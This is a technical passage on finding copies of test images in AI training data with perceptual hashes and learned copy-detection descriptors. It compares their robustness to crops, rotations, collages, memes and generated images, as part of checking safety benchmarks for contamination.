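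Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations, with similar results. At a threshold of 30 bits, it matched 99.96% of the images after a change of file format. Adding a word in one corner usually changed fewer than 20 bits, so PDQ should find many pairs of memes that use the same photograph with different short captions. But PDQ missed just over half of the copies when an opaque logo a quarter as wide as the image's shorter side was added. Cropping away less than 5% of an image was enough to exceed the threshold, and matching deteriorated sharply once rotation reached about 5 degrees.

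McKeown's more recent test used harder edits and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. AUC is the probability that an image is closer to its own edited copy than two unrelated images are to each other. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit | dHash | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
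| White border drawn over the edges | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Another picture placed over the top-left quarter | 0.992 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| Rotated by 15° | 0.808 | 0.675 | 0.502 | 0.988 |
| 25% cropped from the top and left | 0.641 | 0.586 | 0.527 | 0.996 |
| Mirrored | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.515 | 0.930 |

The border results differ from those of the earlier test because McKeown drew this border over the edges of the picture, which left the rest of the content in place. Moving the content damages these hashes much more than covering part of it. PDQ separated copies from unrelated images perfectly even when another picture covered a quarter of the original.

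But a high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable search. AUC gives all pairs equal weight, while the false matches in a large search come from the small fraction of unrelated pairs with the lowest distances. Morra and Lamberti (2019), in *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, point out that even a false match rate of one in a billion pairs would give 500 false alarms when comparing a million images with each other. NeuralHash could have a much higher false match rate than that despite its AUC of 0.996 for cropped images.

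Mirroring is the easiest of these problems to fix. PDQ software can produce eight hashes for each image, covering quarter turns and mirror images. An evaluator needs all eight only for the test images, which are few, and can keep a single hash for each training image. McKeown found a solution that works with existing hashes. Mirroring flips the bits in alternate columns of a pHash or PDQ hash and leaves the others mostly unchanged, so he compared the odd and even columns separately, did the same for rows, and used the closer half of each. This raised PDQ's AUC for mirrored images from 0.515 to 1.000 and pHash's from 0.496 to 0.987. Neither method helps much with cropping. When Dalins and colleagues used the extra hashes on cropped images, the closest still differed by about 57 bits on average.

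PhotoDNA has a similar weakness. Steinebach's *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024) found that it withstood lossy compression but was much less reliable after cropping. NeuralHash's results suggest that hashes from neural networks are generally more reliable when content moves within the image, and they are improving. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) presents DinoHash, which was more robust than NeuralHash to the edits tested.

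### When a hash is enough

Tests with artificial edits measure one change at a time, but copies on the web may combine several. In *Identification of MIR-Flickr Near-duplicate Images*, Connor, MacKenzie-Leigh and colleagues looked for copies that already existed in a collection of a million Flickr photographs. Using several methods and checking the results by eye, they found 1,958 groups of near-duplicates and estimated that few others remained. pHash found 1,130 of these groups, or 58%. But Morra and Lamberti later listed 3,825 groups of edited copies in the same collection. If pHash missed all the additional groups, its recall was about 30%.

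Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also looked for existing duplicates among their photographs of faces. PhotoDNA missed 24% of the duplicate pairs at the stricter of two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended, and 18% at the looser one. They counted some photographs taken in nearly the same pose as duplicates, so some of the missed pairs may be separate photographs rather than copies.

A perceptual hash is therefore most useful as a first pass that takes little storage and computation. A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, so a billion fit in 32 gigabytes. According to docs.rs' *Crate yume_pdq*, the documentation for a fast implementation, a single modern processor can hash an image and search 10 million others in about 20 milliseconds. Aubin and colleagues used pHash to remove about 19.7 million images within each of their sources and another 1.94 million across them. They then ran a learned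 copy detector on the remaining images to find mirrored, cropped and recoloured copies that pHash had missed.

For a benchmark of web photographs such as MSTS, a hash search should find most copies that have only been resized or recompressed. If a person confirms a match, the image can be removed from the clean subset without running another detector. If the search finds nothing, the training data may still contain cropped or rotated copies. People can also evade perceptual hashes on purpose, so finding no matches is especially weak evidence that there are no copies if someone had a reason to hide them.

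## Matching images with learned copy-detection descriptors

Perceptual hashes fail mainly when an edit moves a picture's contents. A neural network can learn to tolerate such edits if its developers include them in training. The network turns each image into a descriptor, usually a few hundred numbers long. The best-known such network is SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which Meta researchers published in 2022. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared it with the perceptual hash PDQ by searching 98,985 product photographs for the originals of edited copies. When they cropped photographs to the central 70% of their width and height, SSCD ranked the original first for 98% of the copies and PDQ for none.

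### Learning from edited copies

Nobody has to label the training images, because software can make copies whose source is already known. SimCLR, a method that Google researchers published in 2020 for learning general image features, works this way:

1. Take a batch of images and make two randomly edited versions of each, for example by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring.
2. Compute a descriptor for every version and scale it to length 1.
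3. Adjust the network so that the two versions of each image get more similar descriptors, and versions of different images get less similar ones.

This is contrastive learning. The third step needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from the goal and that training reduces. The usual choice is InfoNCE. For a version *i* whose partner is *j*, it equals

ℓ(*i*, *j*) = −ln [ exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)/τ) ],

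where *s* is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over every version *k* in the batch except *i* itself. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss depends on the highest similarities.

Suppose a batch has three images: the photograph of bleach, a photograph of a different bottle of bleach, and a photograph of a dog. Editing gives six versions. The table compares one version of the first photograph with the other five, at a temperature of 0.05:

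| Compared with | Similarity | Similarity/τ | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other version of the same photograph | 0.70 | 14 | 1,202,604 |
| Second bottle, version 1 | 0.60 | 12 | 162,755 |
| Second bottle, version 2 | 0.55 | 11 | 59,874 |
| Dog, version 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 7 |
| Dog, version 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |

The true copy accounts for 84% of the total, so the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. If training lowers the second bottle's similarities to 0.40 and 0.35, the loss falls to 0.003. The dog has almost no effect on either figure. Training therefore works almost entirely to separate a picture from others that look like it, which are the most likely to cause false matches.

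However, InfoNCE does not make similarity scores comparable between images. If another photograph's five similarities were all 0.30 lower, its true copy would score 0.40, but its loss would still be 0.17, because the loss depends only on the differences between the similarities. The second bottle in the first example, a false match, scores 0.60, so no single threshold can accept the true copy and reject the false match. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with losses that rank each image's matches separately. It matters when checking a benchmark because an evaluator normally applies one threshold to all the test images.

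### The DISC21 test set

Researchers usually compare copy detectors on DISC21, the dataset that Douze and colleagues built for a 2021 competition. It has 1 million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are edited copies of a reference image and 40,000 have no match. A second set of 50,000 queries has the same proportions but harder edits. According to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022), software made about 60% of the edited queries and people made the rest by hand.

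The metric is micro average precision, or μAP. To compute it, one puts the pairs found for all the queries into a single list, with the most similar first. Then

μAP = Σ *p*(*i*) · Δ*r*(*i*),

where *p*(*i*) is the precision of the first *i* pairs and Δ*r*(*i*) is the increase in recall from adding pair *i*. Only true copies increase recall, so a false match lowers the score by reducing the precision of every true copy below it.

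For example, suppose there are four copies to find, and the list has two true copies, then a false match, then a third true copy, but never the fourth. The μAP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If the false match had been at the top, it would be (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.48. The more common mean average precision ranks the results for each query separately, so it ignores queries that have no match. With μAP, a confident false match for one of those queries lowers the score, which is important for a benchmark in which most images may be clean.

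Papers usually report μAP on a scale from 0 to 100. Douze and colleagues illustrate a score of 62.8 with a detector that, at one threshold, finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and returns 1,500 false matches.

DISC21 scores are weak evidence of how well a detector handles safety benchmarks such as MM-SafetyBench, which contain written requests turned into pictures. Most of DISC21's reference images are Flickr photographs, and a far smaller share of them consist entirely of text than is typical on social media.

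### From SimCLR to SSCD

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) develops SSCD by changing SimCLR one part at a time. The table gives the main steps. The SSCD team used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without its labels. The last column uses score normalisation, a correction applied after training.

| Model | Training images | μAP | μAP with score normalisation |
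|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, features from the main network | ImageNet | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| SSCD without its entropy term, strong blur | ImageNet | 33.0 | 51.6 |
| SSCD, strong blur | ImageNet | 50.4 | 64.5 |
| SSCD, also rotation, text, emoji and JPEG compression | ImageNet | 55.5 | 71.0 |
| SSCD, also mixed images | ImageNet | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| SSCD, all edits | DISC21 training set | 61.5 | 72.5 |

Some of the improvement came from making the training edits more like real ones. SimCLR already uses crops, mirror images and colour changes. Pizzi and colleagues strengthened the blur, then added random text to 10% of images, emoji to 20%, rotation to 10% and JPEG compression to 20%.

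Training also included mixed images, which resemble collages and other partial copies. In 2.5% of cases the software blended two pictures, and in another 2.5% it pasted a rectangle from one into the other. Because a mixed image is a partial copy of both sources, standard InfoNCE would pull it towards one source while pushing it away from the other. The modified loss avoids this by leaving the other source out of the sum.

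Another change concerns how the network summarises the picture. For each visual feature, its last layer produces a grid of values that show how strongly the feature appears in each region. SimCLR takes the average. SSCD uses the generalised mean,

[(*a*₁ᵖ + *a*₂ᵖ + … + *a*ₙᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*), with *p* = 3,

which lies between the average (*p* = 1) and the maximum (very large *p*). Suppose one feature has the value 4 in one region and 0 in three others, while another has the value 1 in all four. Both average 1, but their generalised means are 2.5 and 1. A distinctive detail therefore contributes more to the descriptor, even if it occupies a small part of the picture. Applying this to SimCLR's features, without retraining, raised μAP from 13.1 to 21.5.

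SimCLR also passes its features through a small extra network during training and discards that network afterwards. SSCD replaces it with a single linear layer that produces 512 numbers, and keeps that layer for searches. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 also raised μAP from 14.1 to 26.0 at an intermediate stage.

Training the detector on DISC21's own training images adds 4.7 points before score normalisation but only 0.3 after it. An evaluator who normalises scores therefore loses little by using a detector trained on a different dataset.

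### Spreading descriptors apart

The largest single improvement, from 33.0 to 50.4, came from an additional term in the loss, known as entropy regularisation:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln(minⱼ ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖).

Here *z*ᵢ is the descriptor of image *i*, *N* is the number of images, and the minimum is over all images *j* in the batch that are not copies of *i*. The term depends only on the distance between each image's descriptor and that of its nearest non-copy, so reducing the term pushes those two descriptors apart.

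The push is strongest when the vectors are very close. For vectors of length 1 with similarity *s*, the squared distance is 2 − 2*s*. Reducing the similarity from 0.95 to 0.60 lowers that image's contribution by 1.04, while a further reduction to 0.10 lowers it by only 0.41. Images with close lookalikes therefore move the most, which makes the distance to the nearest non-copy more uniform across images and a single threshold more workable.

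The total loss is InfoNCE plus the entropy term multiplied by a weight, which Pizzi and colleagues set to 30. Weights of 3 and 10 gave μAP scores of 38.0 and 45.3. At weights above 40, training became unstable and tended to spread the descriptors evenly without keeping copies together. The entropy term also raised the share of copies whose correct original ranked first from 58.6% to 69.8%. This is an improvement within each query, so better comparability between queries doesn't explain the whole gain in μAP.

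After training, SSCD whitens its descriptors, which rescales them so that every direction varies equally over a sample of images. Descriptors usually vary more in some directions than in others, and those directions would otherwise dominate the similarity. Whitening matters less for SSCD than for other networks because the entropy term already spreads its descriptors. Without whitening or score normalisation, SSCD trained on ImageNet scored 47.8, compared with 26.8 for the same model without the entropy term.

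### Score normalisation against background images

Even with these changes, some pictures resemble a great many others. A meme in a common format may have a high similarity to thousands of unrelated memes. Score normalisation corrects for this by comparing each test image with a separate collection of background images. If *s*(*q*, *r*) is the similarity between test image *q* and training image *r*, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the three background images most similar to *q*, the corrected score is

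*ŝ*(*q*, *r*) = *s*(*q*, *r*) − [*s*(*q*, *b*₁) + *s*(*q*, *b*₂) + *s*(*q*, *b*₃)]/3.

Suppose the meme has a similarity of 0.70 to an unrelated training image and an average similarity of 0.62 to its three closest background images. A photograph has a similarity of 0.55 to a cropped copy of itself and an average similarity of 0.20 to its background images. Before the correction, the false match ranks higher. Subtracting the background averages reduces the meme's score to 0.08 and the photograph's to 0.35, so the true match ranks higher.

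Normalisation raised SSCD's μAP from 61.5 to 72.5. It had an even larger effect on recall at 90% precision, which rose from 38.3% to 63.1% according to Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*.

Pizzi and colleagues warn that normalisation can make it harder to detect content that resembles the background images. If one of these images is a copy of the test image, normalisation also lowers the score of any real match in the training data. A web crawl would be a risky source of background images for a benchmark of web photographs such as MSTS, unless the evaluator first removed copies of the test images from it.

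Douze and colleagues chose harder edits for DISC21 than people typically make, so DISC21 scores don't directly indicate recall on ordinary copies. On Copydays, a smaller test based on 157 original photographs, SSCD scored a μAP of 98.1 when Pizzi and colleagues added 10,000 unrelated images.

### Copy descriptors and general-purpose embeddings

Many developers already have other uses for networks that turn images into vectors, usually called embeddings. CLIP learns from images and their captions. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images alone and provide general features for tasks such as classification. An evaluator can compare these embeddings by cosine similarity too, but different pictures of the same subject tend to have similar embeddings.

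CLIP's training pulls each picture's vector towards the vector of its caption, so two different photographs captioned "a bottle of bleach" move towards the same point, but a copy detector should keep their vectors apart. Pizzi and colleagues found that these two goals conflict. As they increased the weight of the entropy term, copy detection improved but the features became worse for classifying ImageNet photographs.

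CLIP can overstate contamination, as in Yang and colleagues' rates, and can also skew the clean subset. If the training data has many photographs of household products, CLIP may flag most of the household products in the benchmark, leaving mostly images of less common subjects. A change in the safety score on that subset could then result from the change in subjects rather than the removal of copies.

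SSCD makes some of the same mistakes. Pizzi and colleagues say that it may match separate photographs of one landmark, and that it is imprecise for images made up entirely of text because it learns to ignore added text. Ignoring text helps it match memes that share a photograph but have different captions, but it could also produce many false matches among pictures of written requests. This is another reason to compare the text of those pictures instead.

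Copy descriptors have a large advantage on DISC21. In Pizzi and colleagues' evaluation, SSCD scored 61.5, or 72.5 with score normalisation, while the original 2021 DINO scored 32.2, or 53.8 with normalisation. The test may favour SSCD because SSCD was trained on edits similar to those in DISC21. But SSCD still scored 50.4 when trained on ImageNet using only SimCLR's edits with a stronger blur, so the similarity in edits can't explain the whole difference.

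Results on product photographs are closer. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied 35 edits and set each method's threshold to allow one false match per 10 million pairs. They counted a copy as found only if its original ranked first and passed the threshold.

| Method | Type | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2021 competition's descriptor track | Copy descriptor | 75.5% |
| SSCD | Copy descriptor | 71.2% |
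| DINOv2, base size | General-purpose | 65.0% |
| DINOv2, small size | General-purpose | 61.2% |
| PDQ, including mirrored and turned versions | Perceptual hash | 54.6% |
| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 49.5% |

Before scoring, they removed pairs that looked like copies already in the catalogue, including any with a DINOv2 similarity of at least 0.95 or an SSCD similarity of at least 0.80. Some of those pairs may have been different photographs of similar products, in which case the test left out some of the hardest cases for both networks.

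A more direct test is NDEC, a version of DISC21 with added hard negatives (images that look alike but are not copies). *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (Kim, Woo and Nang, 2024) gives conflicting NDEC scores for SSCD. With score normalisation, the paper's table lists SSCD at 46.6 and the better of two DINO models at 26.2, but its text puts SSCD at 23.3, slightly below that DINO model. It is therefore unclear from these figures how much better SSCD is at rejecting lookalikes.

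The main practical argument for DINOv2 is its licence, which allows commercial use. SSCD's code is also free to use, but its trained weights have no licence of their own, and the DISC21 images they were trained on are for non-commercial use only. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore leave SSCD out of their recommendations for commercial services, and DINOv2 was the best of the remaining methods. A general-purpose embedding such as DINOv2 may also be better for checking whether the training data covers a test's subjects, rather than whether it contains copies.

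Yang and colleagues chose CLIP, while Aubin and colleagues chose a copy descriptor. Facebook's production system computes both perceptual hashes and learned descriptors for each upload, according to Douze and colleagues. SSCD remains a common reference point in research; for example, *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (2025) uses it with score normalisation as the baseline for finding copied video.

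### Descriptors since SSCD

Later work has tried to make descriptors smaller, to make their similarities more comparable, or to match individual parts of a picture. The table compares μAP scores on DISC21:

| Descriptor | μAP | With score normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD (2022) | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| SSCD, larger version (2022) | 63.7 | 75.3 |
| RDCD, 256 numbers (2024) | 52.7 | 65.7 |
| CopyNCE (February 2026) | 70.5 | 72.6 |
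| DINOv3 trained for copy detection (October 2026) | 55.9 | 68.5 |

RDCD, from Kim and colleagues, is a small network trained to reproduce the similarities that SSCD computes. Its advantage is that its descriptors take up less storage. An SSCD descriptor is 2,048 bytes at standard precision, or about 2 terabytes for a billion images, compared with 32 gigabytes for PDQ hashes. The smallest version of RDCD uses 64 numbers per image, or 256 gigabytes for a billion images. That version scored 43.9, while a network of the same size trained by SSCD's method scored 38.2.

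The DINOv3 result comes from *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning*, which addresses InfoNCE's problem with comparing similarities across images by using a loss that approximates μAP. Computing μAP involves counting how many pairs score higher than each true pair, and those counts change in jumps, so they give no useful gradient for training. The loss replaces each comparison with a smooth function and compares every true pair with all the other pairs in the batch.

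DINOv3 scored 55.9 with this loss and 50.2 with InfoNCE. The InfoNCE version would have scored 66.0 without the queries that have no match, so false matches for those queries lowered its score by almost 16 points. These scores are comparable only with others from the same paper, which reports 51.6 for the larger SSCD, while Pizzi and colleagues reported 63.7.

CopyNCE, from Lu and colleagues, has the highest score without normalisation. Their software records where every pixel came from as it edits the training images. The network divides each image into small square patches, and an additional loss trains it to match each patch in a copy with the patches it came from, giving more weight to those that contributed more pixels. This loss accounts for only 1.6 points of the score. Training on difficult lookalikes contributed more, and leaving them out reduced μAP from 70.5 to 61.8.

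With score normalisation, CopyNCE's lead over the standard SSCD shrinks from 9 points to 0.1, and the larger SSCD scores higher than both. At 90% precision, CopyNCE still has higher recall than the standard SSCD (68.4% compared with 63.1%). An evaluator who already uses SSCD would probably gain more from adding normalisation than from switching to CopyNCE without it.

Lu and colleagues also trained a network that examines two images together instead of computing a separate descriptor for each. The network scored 83.5, but it has to process every pair, so it is practical only for checking a short list of candidates.

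## Which image changes defeat the detectors

Someone checking a safety benchmark needs to know which edits a detector can handle, because copies of safety images often take particular forms, such as captioned memes or screenshots of social media posts. An overall score such as μAP doesn't show this. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, for which Douze and colleagues built DISC21.

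### The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge

*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* reports that about 200 participants reached the final phase, which had two tracks. In the descriptor track, participants submitted a vector of 256 numbers for each image, and the organisers matched images by the distance between vectors. The matching track allowed any method, including networks that examine two images together.

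Participants tested their methods on DISC21's first set of queries and received the correct answers for half of them. The organisers then released a second, harder set for the final ranking. It included some new edits, because a detector in real use must handle edits its developers did not foresee, such as a new meme format or photo filter.

Lu and colleagues list the final scores of the leading entries with published methods. In the same table, they include their own CopyNCE, which they tested later under the same rules.

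| Track | Entry | μAP | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | lyakaap (winner) | 63.5 | 55.4% |
| Descriptor | S-square | 59.1 | 50.9% |
| Descriptor | VisionForce | 57.9 | 48.9% |
| Descriptor | CopyNCE (2026) | 65.8 | 61.0% |
| Matching | VisionForce (winner) | 83.3 | 73.1% |
| Matching | Separate | 82.9 | 79.2% |
| Matching | imgFp | 76.8 | 67.2% |
| Matching | CopyNCE (2026) | 85.6 | 80.0% |

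The winner of the matching track scored about 20 points higher than the winner of the descriptor track. In the matching track, VisionForce had a higher μAP than Separate, but Separate found more copies at 90% precision, which may matter more to an evaluator who uses a single threshold. CopyNCE beat each winner by only 2.3 points, so the copies that were hard to find in 2021 are probably still hard to find.

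### Estimating the effect of each edit

Most of the copies made by software combine several edits. For example, 2,340 of them have four edits and only 132 have one, which is too few to measure the effect of each edit on its own. The organisers therefore used a simple model. Each copy has one original, so they scored an entry on each copy by the rank it gave that original: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. This is the average precision (AP) for that copy. The model assumes that every edit lowers it by a fixed penalty:

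AP = 1 − (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ),

where *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the penalties for the *n* edits in the copy.

Suppose an entry's average AP is 0.70 for copies with a crop and a blur, 0.75 for copies with a crop and a colour change, and 0.95 for copies with a blur and a colour change. The penalties in these pairs must add up to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, so they must be 0.25 for the crop, 0.05 for the blur and 0 for the colour change. The challenge had 31 kinds of edit and thousands of copies, so no set of penalties fitted every copy exactly. For each entry, the organisers chose the penalties with the smallest total squared error.

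Pasting the original onto an unrelated picture generally caused the largest penalties. Heavy cropping was also among the hardest edits, even in the matching track. Rotation and other geometric edits usually caused small penalties, but some entries struggled with particular ones. For example, VisionForce did badly on images flipped top to bottom and two other teams did badly on rotation, probably because they had not trained on those edits. The edits the challenge included to imitate deliberate evasion did relatively little harm overall.

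The organisers call the model very rough. It assumes that penalties add up, but they found that each additional edit lowered the AP by more than the one before. A blur that hardly matters on its own may therefore hide a match if the picture has also been cropped. The choice of detector also mattered more on copies with more edits. The leading entries differed by less than 0.05 in average AP on copies with few edits, and by more than 0.2 on copies with many.

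VisionForce's matching entry found the original about half the time when only 6–12% of the original's surface remained. When the original covered less than 20% of an unrelated picture, the entry found it about 80% of the time. These figures include only queries that have a match, and they exclude false alarms. A search with a strict threshold would find fewer copies.

### Comparing regions and pairs

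A network computes each descriptor from a single image, so the descriptor may omit the small detail that would reveal a match with another image. The leading matching entries dealt with this in different ways.

VisionForce compared each whole query image with parts of each reference image, and parts of the query with the whole reference image, then kept the highest similarity. A detector trained to find pasted pictures selected some of the parts. The team also combined 33 networks. The resulting descriptors took up about 900 gigabytes for a million reference images, compared with 1 gigabyte for a typical entry in the descriptor track. At VisionForce's rate, a training set of a billion images would need about 900 terabytes.

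Separate used descriptors to find likely originals, then passed each pair of images, side by side, to a second network that judged whether they matched. imgFp cut out pasted pictures and compared small distinctive points in the two images.

*Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (2021) describes the winning descriptor entry, which was trained on difficult edits. The method also shifts each descriptor away from those of similar training images, which builds score normalisation into the descriptor.

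In Lu and colleagues' 12-layer network, the early layers process each image separately and the later ones process both images together. The network scored 79.4 on DISC21 with two joint layers, 83.5 with four and 84.0 with six. Training it to match individual patches added 12.6 points, far more than the same training added to their descriptor. Comparing crops as well as whole images raised the score from 83.5 to 87.4.

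### Edits that were not in the training data

Most tests of copy detectors use edits similar to the ones in the detectors' training, which can make the results look too good. In *AnyPattern*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected 100 kinds of edit and reserved ten for testing. The 100 include memes, screenshots, collages, and filters that make a photograph look like a cartoon or an oil painting.

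When trained on a small set of image edits, SSCD scored a μAP of 14.2 on copies made with ten edits left out of training. Training on the other 90 edits raised this to 39.8, but it scored 77.5 on copies made with the edits it had trained on. CLIP scored below 10 on copies made with the ten unseen edits.

Wang and colleagues then gave the detector an automatically chosen example with each query, pairing an original image with a copy whose edits resembled the query's. This raised SSCD's score on unseen edits to 53.9 without retraining it for those edits. The method worked only for detectors trained on the large set of edits.

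Retraining a detector on the new edits can make it worse at detecting the old ones. When Wang and colleagues retrained their own detector with 200,000 images, its score on the new edits rose from 42.8 to 67.5, but its score on the original 90 edits fell from 79.4 to 20.1. With 20,000 images, it scored 60.0 on the new edits and 73.3 on the old ones. An evaluator who adapts a detector to screenshots, for example, should check that it still finds ordinary crops, or keep the old detector and combine the matches from both.

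An evaluator can also test a detector directly by editing a few hundred of the benchmark's images in the ways they expect to find online, mixing the edited images into a sample of the training data, and counting how many the detector finds.

### Collages and screenshots

A collage is hard to match to the pictures in it because its descriptor has to represent all of them at once. Suppose it contains *k* unrelated pictures of equal size. As a simplification, assume that the pictures' descriptors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the collage's descriptor points in the direction of their sum. The sum has length √*k*, so the collage's cosine similarity to each picture is 1/√*k*, which is 0.50 for four pictures and 0.33 for nine. Both are well below the 0.75 threshold that Aubin and colleagues used to find near-duplicates.

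*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) tested partial copies by replacing 25% or 50% of one image with patches from another. SSCD's similarity scores varied widely at both levels. A single threshold would therefore detect some of these partial copies and miss others with the same amount of shared content.

Cutting training images into parts can let a detector find a test photograph inside a collage. If a test photograph of bleach fills one quarter of a training collage, the descriptor for that quarter should closely match the photograph's descriptor. But the evaluator doesn't know which training images are collages, so they would have to cut up all of them. Storing one descriptor for the whole image, four for its quarters and nine for its ninths takes 14 times as much space as storing only the whole-image descriptor.

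The opposite case, in which the benchmark image is the collage and one of its pictures is in the training data, takes much less work because the evaluator has to cut up only the benchmark images. Cropping works the same way. If the training data contains a small crop of a benchmark image, comparing parts of the benchmark image may be enough, but if the benchmark image is itself the crop, the evaluator has to compare parts of the training images.

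A screenshot both shrinks the picture and surrounds it with text, buttons and other content. A detector for pasted pictures, like VisionForce's, could find the picture inside the screenshot so that the evaluator can compare it alone.

### Memes and pictures of text

SSCD tends to ignore text, so it can treat two images of written requests as copies if they share a font and background, even when the requests are for help with different crimes. Pizzi and colleagues found that SSCD was still somewhat insensitive to text even when they left text out of the training edits.

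Memes are more complicated because two memes that use the same photograph count as copies, even if their captions differ. If a test meme uses a popular photograph, the training data may contain thousands of matches with other captions. Removing every test meme with a match could leave very few, and it would treat a shared photograph the same as a copy of the entire meme.

Evaluators can extract meme captions with text-recognition software and compare them separately from the photographs. If the photograph and caption both match, the training data contains the complete meme, and evaluators can check its label to see whether the contamination is joint. If only the photograph matches, the model has trained on the background but not on the combination of picture and words that makes the meme hateful or harmless.

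### Photographs that look like copies

Separate photographs of the same face or landmark also cause false matches. In the 2021 challenge, 5% of the images showed faces, and every entry in the organisers' comparison scored lower on these than on other images. False matches often showed the same face or object from a slightly different angle. Such errors could affect benchmarks that test whether a model protects people's privacy, because public events produce many similar photographs of the same person.

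DISC21 has few such lookalikes, so three members of the VisionForce team built NDEC, which they describe in *A Benchmark and Asymmetrical-Similarity Learning for Practical Image Copy Detection* (Wang, Sun and Yang, 2022). NDEC adds 24,252 lookalikes to about 25,000 queries from DISC21. The researchers used a network to find photographs that closely resembled a reference image, then removed the real copies by hand.

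All five leading challenge methods tested on NDEC did much worse there than on DISC21, with μAP falling by 23 to 39 points. VisionForce's matching method fell from 90.1 on the DISC21 test to 58.9 on NDEC. Of its 5,009 most confident matches on NDEC, 2,836 were true copies, a precision of 57%. Lookalikes make up about half of NDEC's queries, so precision could be higher on a benchmark with more varied images. But in a test with a simpler detector, adding only a quarter of the lookalikes still lowered μAP from 72.4 to 58.4.

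Wang and colleagues tried to filter out lookalikes using the fact that a crop contains less of the scene than its original. They trained a network to give longer vectors to images with more content. If a query's vector is longer than the reference image's, the query is unlikely to be a crop of the reference, so the filter rejects the match. This reduced VisionForce's false matches from 2,173 to 583, but also removed 609 of its 2,836 true matches.

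The filter is risky for a contamination check. If the training data contains a crop of a test image and the test image is the query, the filter would reject the pair because the test image has more content. But the pair is still a copy, whichever image is the crop, so some of NDEC's lookalikes might also count as copies in such a check.

Comparing pairs of images helps with lookalikes but doesn't solve the problem. The pair network from Lu and colleagues scored 72.5 on NDEC, while the best method from Wang and colleagues scored 64.1. At 90% precision, however, the pair network found only 36.8% of the copies, compared with 78.2% on the final queries of the 2021 challenge without additional training on the challenge's development queries.

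### Images redrawn by a generative model

A diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, can reproduce a picture from its training data with a different pose, background or style. The result may contain no pixels from the original, so it is harder to say whether it counts as a copy.

*Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats copying as a matter of degree. Its dataset, D-Rep, has 40,000 pairs, each with a real image from the web and a similar image generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ten trained annotators rated how much of the real image the generated one reproduced, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (everything). About 16% of the pairs received a 0 and 7% a 5, so more than three-quarters were in between.

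Existing detectors agreed poorly with these ratings. The correlation was 0.29 for SSCD, 0.39 for DINOv2 and 0.47 for the vision-language model GPT-4V, where 1 means perfect linear agreement. Wang and colleagues then trained a detector, PDF-Embedding, on the rated pairs, and it reached 0.56. It estimates a probability for each of the six ratings, and its training penalises estimates less when they are closer to the correct rating.

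This detector compared images from six generators with 12 million web images. Between 11% and 20% of the generated images had a match with an estimated rating of 4 or 5. But some of those matches would not count as copies under a strict definition. In one, the generated image shows the whole body of the film character Groot, while the web image shows only the face, so the generated image could be a new picture of the same subject.

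Two images can also get a high rating while sharing little visual detail. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* compared PDF-Embedding's ratings with a separate measure of how much of the original's local detail a generated image reuses. Among pairs that PDF-Embedding rated 5, this measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.93, where 1 means the whole image was reused.

SSCD can also give high similarity scores to images that are not duplicates. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used it to compare images generated from 100,000 users' captions with about 400 million images from the generator's training data. It found real duplicates, but some pairs scored high only because the generated image had a simple texture.

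Evaluators need to check generated benchmarks such as MM-SafetyBench for images based on older originals. If a test image was released after a model's training data was collected, the model can't have trained on that file, but the file may still closely reproduce a web image in the training data. When a match is uncertain, the evaluator can record how similar the two images are instead of deciding yes or no.

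The table lists the main changes and ways to deal with them. Two rows describe false matches between images that are not copies.

| Change | Perceptual hashes | Descriptors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompression or resizing | Little effect | Little effect | Usually none needed |
| Mirroring or rotation | Often miss the copy | Usually find it if training included the edit | Search with mirrored and rotated versions of the test images |
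| Light crop | PDQ often misses the copy | Usually find it | Use a descriptor |
| Heavy crop | Miss the copy | Often miss it | Compare parts of images, then examine likely pairs together |
| Collage, screenshot or pasting onto another picture | Usually miss the copy | Often miss it | Cut out the pasted picture or compare regions |
| New caption on the same photograph | Usually match if the text is short | Usually match | Compare the captions separately |
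| Different text with the same layout (not a copy) | May match falsely | May match falsely | Compare the text |
| Edit missing from the detector's training | Depends on how far the contents move | Can become much less reliable | Train on more kinds of edit, or supply example pairs |
| Another photograph of the same face or scene (not a copy) | Sometimes match falsely | Often match falsely | Compare the pair in detail and check by eye |
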